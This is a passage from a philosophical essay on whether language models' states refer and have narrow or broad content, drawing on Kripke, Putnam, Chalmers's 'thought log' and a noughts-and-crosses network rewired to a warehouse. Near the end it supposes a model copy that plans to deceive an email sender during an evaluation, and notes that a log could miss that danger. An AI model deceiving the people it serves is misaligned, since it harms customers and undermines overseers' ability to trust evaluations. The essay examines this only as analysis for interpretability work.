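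Rhee tries to fill part of this gap. A chain of past uses explains how "Paris" is connected to a city, but not how a model distinguishes Paris, France, from Paris, Texas. Rhee proposes that reference depends on a *referential profile*, a structured set of descriptions, inferences, uses and corrections through which an expression picks something out. Human profiles also include memories, perceptions and feelings. In a model, training converts the relations that human practice has left in language into numerical relations, and context determines which of them become active. Rhee concludes that models may have a derivative form of reference that depends on language, but does not claim that they refer as people do.

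A profile plausibly explains how a model chooses between two cities called Paris. It explains less well what determines a name's reference, because a profile can be wrong. Many people know of Peano only as the man who first stated certain axioms of arithmetic, but Kripke pointed out that Richard Dedekind had discovered them earlier. If a name referred to whoever best fit the profile, these people would be talking about Dedekind when they said "Peano". Rhee accepts that a chain of past uses connects a name to its referent and so can avoid this result, but then the profile explains only how a model uses the reference, not where it comes from.

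### Do models ever leave the text?

Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, hold that models do not solve the grounding problem but get round it by using content that people have already connected with the world. They compare two routes from a person's question, *h*, to a set of propositions. On the human route, an ideally informed person consults reliable sources and interprets them. On the model's route, the person writes a prompt, the model produces tokens, and the person interprets those. The model's answer is sound if

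P_AI(*h*) ⊆ P_human(*h*)

The model's answer contains a hallucination if a user finds any proposition in it that the ideal person could not have drawn from the sources. An answer can therefore be false without being a hallucination. If Poland's capital moved to Kraków and all the usual sources were out of date, "Warsaw" would be false, but the ideal person could still have drawn it from those sources.

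People also have a direct relation to the world through experience, while the model's route does not include one. This is a fair description of a model that works only with text. But the framework deliberately leaves out the network's statistical workings and assigns propositions to the model's outputs only when a user interprets them, so it has no place for an internal state with content of its own. Someone who thinks that training gives internal states content could accept the whole comparison and say that it omits the relevant part.

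Most people can think about uranium without having had direct access to it, so a text-only model's lack of direct access to the world does not settle whether its states are about the world. A better argument for the sceptic is that a person who reads about uranium already has ideas of metal, weight and heat, which she acquired partly by touching and seeing things, whereas the model has borrowed all its ideas from other people. Coelho Mollo and Millière concede that this is a substantial difference from animals. The difference matters if each thinker needs some contact of her own with the world before she can borrow other ideas, but not if contact by others in the community is enough. Kripke's account of how names pass between speakers does not settle which condition is right. It shows only that a speaker can use a name to refer to something she has never encountered, and all his speakers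 have plenty of contact with other things.

### Does the explanation presuppose representation?

Wu (2026), in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, criticises theories of content more generally. These theories usually address what determines the content of a state that already represents something, while Wu asks how a physical system first comes to have such states. Wu argues that the main theories, including teleosemantics, rely at some step on concepts that apply only to systems that already represent. Dretske, for example, explained how an indicator becomes a representation during a period of learning. Wu objects that the indicator can acquire its new purpose only in a system that already has the right organisation.

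The charge of circularity has some force against the argument from post-training. The judges can reward true answers only because they already have beliefs about what is true, so the explanation of the model's content starts from human content. It therefore can't explain how representation first arose. But it can explain the model's content without circularity, because the judges' beliefs are not the model's states. The charge has less force against selection in general. Ancestral hoverflies that turned by the formula caught more females, and we can say this without mentioning what the flies represented. Similarly, we can explain why Othello-GPT's states survived training in terms of moves and errors, without mentioning what the states meant.

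Wu could reply that such histories explain only useful correlations, which fall short of full representation. Wu requires that a state be directed at something, that the system use it in a way that is sensitive to what it is about, and that it can be wrong. The last requirement is strict, because the error must count as a failure within the system's own organisation and not only for an outside observer. Teleosemantics has no such requirement. A frog that swallows a lead pellet may never register a mistake, but on Millikan's theory its state was still false because of what happened to its ancestors. If error must register in the system itself, past training would not be enough to make a language model's states representations, and past selection might not be enough for the frog's.

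## Can an AI system's states be described by narrow content alone?

If what a network's states are about depends on its training or surroundings, someone who knew all its weights and activations might still not know what it believes or wants. Chalmers raises this difficulty for *propositional interpretability*, the project of explaining AI systems in terms of their beliefs, goals and similar attitudes. He suggests that narrow content may be enough for many of the project's purposes.

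### The thought log

Probes usually look for single concepts, but the same concepts can occur in very different attitudes. In Chalmers's example, a system might believe that lenders often refuse loans to members of some group, or it might have this as a goal. His long-term aim is a *thought log*, a running list of a system's attitudes. For a chess program, the log might record that the program has the goal of winning, that it assigns a probability of 0.8 to winning if it moves its queen to f8, and that it now has the goal of making that move.

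The project comes from an idea of David Lewis, who in 1974 imagined knowing all the physical facts about a man called Karl and asked how to work out Karl's beliefs, desires and meanings from them. For a neural network, the computational facts include its structure, weights, activations, inputs, outputs and history. Researchers can know nearly all of these, whereas nobody could know nearly all the physical facts about Karl. But if Putnam is right about Oscar and Twin Oscar, the same computational facts are compatible with different beliefs.

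Chalmers describes three ways to deal with this:

- Interpreters can include the environment among the facts they start from. It is not obvious in advance how to specify it, however, and some of the relevant facts may be unknown.
- They can restrict the log to narrow content.
- They can use environmental facts where they have them, and relatively narrow descriptions elsewhere, such as "the clear liquid around here" instead of "water".

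He defends narrow content only briefly. He has argued elsewhere that all mental states have it, and he thinks that replacing "water" with the description usually loses little explanatory power. This is plausible for Oscar's behaviour, since Oscar would turn on the tap whichever liquid came out.

Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, argue that looking inside the system is the wrong place to start. They imagine a program, SmartCredit, trained to match the credit scores that human assessors had given in millions of old cases. It gives Lucie a score of 550, and her bank refuses her a mortgage. The bank can show her every calculation, but none of them explains why "550" is an assessment of her creditworthiness. Cappelen and Dever compare searching for content in a network's computations to examining banknotes and gold coins under a microscope to find out what makes them valuable.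 They accept that internal states may help determine content, but hold that the environment and society do too.

The comparison also suggests that an internal description is useful for predicting what a system will do. A vending machine accepts a banknote because of the note's size and ink, and it would accept a good enough forgery. To predict whether the machine will accept a note, we need to know the note's physical details but not its value.

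### Meaning as a role

If narrow content can describe language models, conceptual role is an obvious candidate for that content. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, argue that a model's states get meaning from their relations to one another. Their example is the postage stamp. Stamps could be made of clear glass or be larger than a house, and intelligent ants might use pheromones as stamps. Nobody has considered all the possibilities, so Piantadosi and Hill conclude that the things the term refers to can't determine the concept. The concept's role is roughly that people pay for a stamp and attach it to a letter to have it delivered. A model that assigns high probability to people attaching stamps to letters for delivery has acquired part of this role.

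They think that models can learn such roles from text because people's own concepts shaped the text, much as astronomers can build a theory of gravity from the Moon's movements because gravity produced them. They also hold that we can tell what a model means only from how its internal states are related, not from its training data or objective. Coelho Mollo and Millière, who look to what training selected to determine content, would disagree.

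Later writers have questioned whether models' internal states have the right kind of conceptual role. Piantadosi and Hill rely partly on evidence that models and people agree on which concepts are similar, but *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) points out that conceptual role traditionally also requires sensitivity to inferences and to how concepts combine. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, doubt that language models' processing resembles the inferences the theory describes, such as the step from "dog" to "animal".

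Chalmers discusses a 2022 experiment in which Meng and colleagues changed an early language model, GPT-J, so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The model then advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome. But when others gave it a sentence beginning "Rome has a tower called", it did not continue with the Eiffel Tower. The edited state had only some of the inferential connections that a belief would have.

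A different objection is that even a complete role would not be enough. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, grant for the sake of argument that a model uses "and" according to the right rules, but reply that an electronic AND-gate has the same structure. Its output is 1 only when both inputs are 1, but 1 and 0 could stand for "true" and "false", "bright" and "dim" or any other pair of states. The structure amounts to the concept "and" only if the inputs already express something true or false.

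We can extend their example by letting 1 stand for "false" and 0 for "true". The output is then false only when both inputs are false, which is the rule for "or". The same gate therefore computes "and" on one reading and "or" on the other.

The same problem arises for names. "The evening star is a planet" is true and "The North Star is a planet" is false, and *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (2025) attributes the difference to what the names refer to. A name's role connects it with other words and thoughts, but does not by itself determine which object in the sky makes a sentence true or false.

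Piantadosi and Hill treat reference as an optional part of a concept's role that matters for only some concepts. This may answer the objection about truth. But if a role includes connections with objects outside the system, duplicates of the system in different surroundings could have different roles, so the role would no longer be narrow.

### One network in two environments

None of these authors gives the following example. Suppose that engineers train a network to play noughts and crosses. Nine input channels report whether each square is empty, the network's own or its opponent's, and nine outputs choose a square. The engineers number the squares and their channels like this:

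| 2 | 7 | 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 5 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 8 |

Every row, column and diagonal adds up to 15, and no other set of three different numbers from 1 to 9 does. The engineers can therefore disconnect the network from the board and connect it to a warehouse where two buyers take turns claiming crates that weigh from 1 to 9 kg. The first buyer to hold three crates that total exactly 15 kg wins a contract. Channel 6 now carries information about the 6 kg crate instead of the top right square. The network plays as well as before, although its training had nothing to do with weight.

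Suppose the other side has taken 2 and 7 and needs only 6 to win. An internal state, T, becomes active and makes the network take 6. In the warehouse, however, somebody has mislabeled the sixth crate, which really weighs 8 kg.

| | Board game | Warehouse |
|---|---|---|
| How each internal state leads to the next | The same | The same |
| Response when the other side holds 2 and 7 | Takes 6 | Takes 6 |
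| What T is about | The top right square | The crate labelled 6 kg |
| Is it true that 6 would let the other side win? | Yes, it would complete a row | No, the total would be 17 kg |
| Who loses if the network wins | A computer program | A person |

The first two rows describe what *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (2026) calls implementation, which is how a system's mechanisms affect its later states. According to the paper, a label such as "1" is conventional, but the causal structure is not. Studying only the first two rows would not give someone enough information to fill in the other three.

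The row about T is open to dispute. If the engineers moved the network this morning, a theory that ties content to training implies that T is still about a square, just as a newly moved Oscar would still be thinking about H2O. To avoid this objection, suppose instead that the engineers train two copies from the same starting weights, one on the board and one in the warehouse, and both happen to receive the same inputs and rewards in the same order. The copies end up with identical weights and identical computational histories, because those histories include the signals but not their sources.

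Hattiangadi and Schoubye describe a similar pair. They imagine a community that speaks English\*, a language with the syntax of English but a wildly different interpretation. If English\* text had the same statistics as English text, a model trained on it would plausibly learn the same weights as one trained on English and produce the same outputs. They argue from this that a model is not sensitive to whether its text is intelligible, and they think its outputs are meaningless anyway because it lacks the necessary intentions. But someone who accepts broad content could say that both models produce meaningful sentences with different meanings, as Oscar and Twin Oscar do. The case shows that the weights alone do not determine what the outputs mean, but the outputs may still have a meaning.

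Text about one world would fit another so well only by a remarkable coincidence. But AI systems often have duplicates in different surroundings simply because companies run many copies of one model. Evaluators might send one copy an email from an invented customer, while a real customer sends another copy an identical email. If nothing random affects the processing, the two copies go through the same internal states.

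An interpreter has to draw the system's boundary before claiming that any content is narrow, because the boundary affects which systems count as internal duplicates. *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics* (2024) asks whether copies of a network on computers of different power are internal duplicates, and whether a database that a system regularly consults is part of it. If the database is part of the system, copies with different databases are not duplicates, so content that depends on what is in the database could still be narrow. If the database is outside the system, that content is broad.

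### Which questions need the environment?

A description of a state's role can be very useful for predicting a system's next output, which does not require knowing what is at the other end of the channels. *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) distinguishes two ways of identifying a model's state, by what the model reports or by what it does next and how it revises. The two methods gave different results in smaller models. When a smaller model was told a rate, the estimate it reported changed but how it continued did not. Showing it a record had the opposite effect. Studying the role of a smaller model's state is therefore a better way to predict what the model will do than relying on its reports. The methods agreed more closely in larger models.

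An interpreter can also find some errors without looking at the environment. If T became active when the other side held 2 and 3, which would need 10 to reach 15, the interpreter could detect the fault from the signals on the channels alone. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) considers a similar case, in which two different inputs put most of a network into the state it normally enters when the inputs are the same. But somebody would have to weigh the crate to discover that its label is wrong, because nothing on the channels could reveal that error.

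Whether beliefs are inconsistent can depend on whether we consider their narrow or broad content, as with Pierre and his two names for London. Language models may have the same problem, since Chalmers reports that the method Meng and colleagues used seems to handle "cheese" and "fromage" quite separately. Suppose a model gives one answer about a city in French and the opposite answer in English because it has failed to connect the city's two names. To judge whether the model reasoned badly, an interpreter needs to know how it represents the city under each name, which narrow content is supposed to capture. A traveller who relies on both answers needs to know that they are about the same city and can't both be true.

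Similarly, a state's role may show whether it is a belief or a goal, but not whom the goal concerns. If the copy with the invented customer plans to deceive the sender of the email, the copy with the real customer has a plan with the same narrow content. Whether there is a person to deceive depends on who sent the email.

This example also supports Chalmers. Evaluators who find the plan in the test can infer that the other copy will act on it too, because the difference between the customers has no effect on either copy. If a log recorded only that the first plan concerned nobody real, evaluators relying on it would miss the danger. Narrow content ignores the difference between the customers, which is an advantage for predicting behaviour.

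### Does narrow content do the work?

Critics of narrow content can reply that these uses need no content at all. In *Narrow content*, Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne deny that narrow content can play the roles its defenders give it in explaining action and knowledge. We can predict that the network will take 6 from its dispositions alone. We may be able to explain why a model contradicts itself just by knowing that its states for "Londres" and "London" are not connected.

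Chalmers accepts that purely algorithmic explanations of AI systems may predict everything in principle, but he thinks that people could not follow them, and that they would miss generalisations and fail to give the system's reasons. Suppose that two models with very different weights each judge that a file is damaged and restore a backup. A list of their weights would not reveal what they have in common. This is a good reason to describe systems by their attitudes, but it does not show that the contents of those attitudes are narrow. The example itself uses an ordinary description, "the file is damaged", which is about a particular file.

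Narrower wording is hard to find. Lepore and Loewer's objection to descriptions applies here too, since the word "liquid" in "the clear liquid around here" may itself have broad content. For a language model, the words "around here" are also a problem. Oscar has lakes around him, but a model that has only read text has had no contact with the water near its data centre. A better description might be "the stuff that the people who wrote my training text called 'water'". This still describes a substance rather than a word, but it assumes that the model's states represent something beyond the text. Chalmers calls it "tricky" whether a pure language model's attitudes are mainly about words or also about the world, though he thinks such a model can at least represent the structure of the non-linguistic world.

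His own definition avoids some of these problems by basing narrow content on what a thinker should conclude if a complete hypothesis about its surroundings is true. Researchers could give a language model a short version of such a hypothesis and ask whether water would then be XYZ, but they would learn only what the model is disposed to answer, not what it should conclude. They could not put the hypothesis to the noughts-and-crosses network or to an animal. For a simple network, the narrow content would probably have to be a role, which brings back the problem that a role has no truth conditions.

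The argument that narrow content needs ever more parameters is less of a problem in practice. A log can distinguish the two customers by recording which copy had a thought and when. If one copy contained two matching states about different things, as Mirror Man does, the log could give each state its own label. But the labels, together with facts about the environment, would then determine which state was true.

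Chalmers's third option, which mixes environmental facts with relatively narrow descriptions, therefore looks more promising than a log of strictly narrow contents. It also fits the idea that content can be narrow relative to a chosen range of environments. If the range includes only games of noughts and crosses, all duplicates of the network within that range share the content that the opponent threatens to take the top right square. An interpreter can then describe the network in these ordinary words and still predict what every copy will do. But if somebody connects a copy to the warehouse, its owner will need to know which crate is on channel 6, and no record of the network's internal states contains that information.
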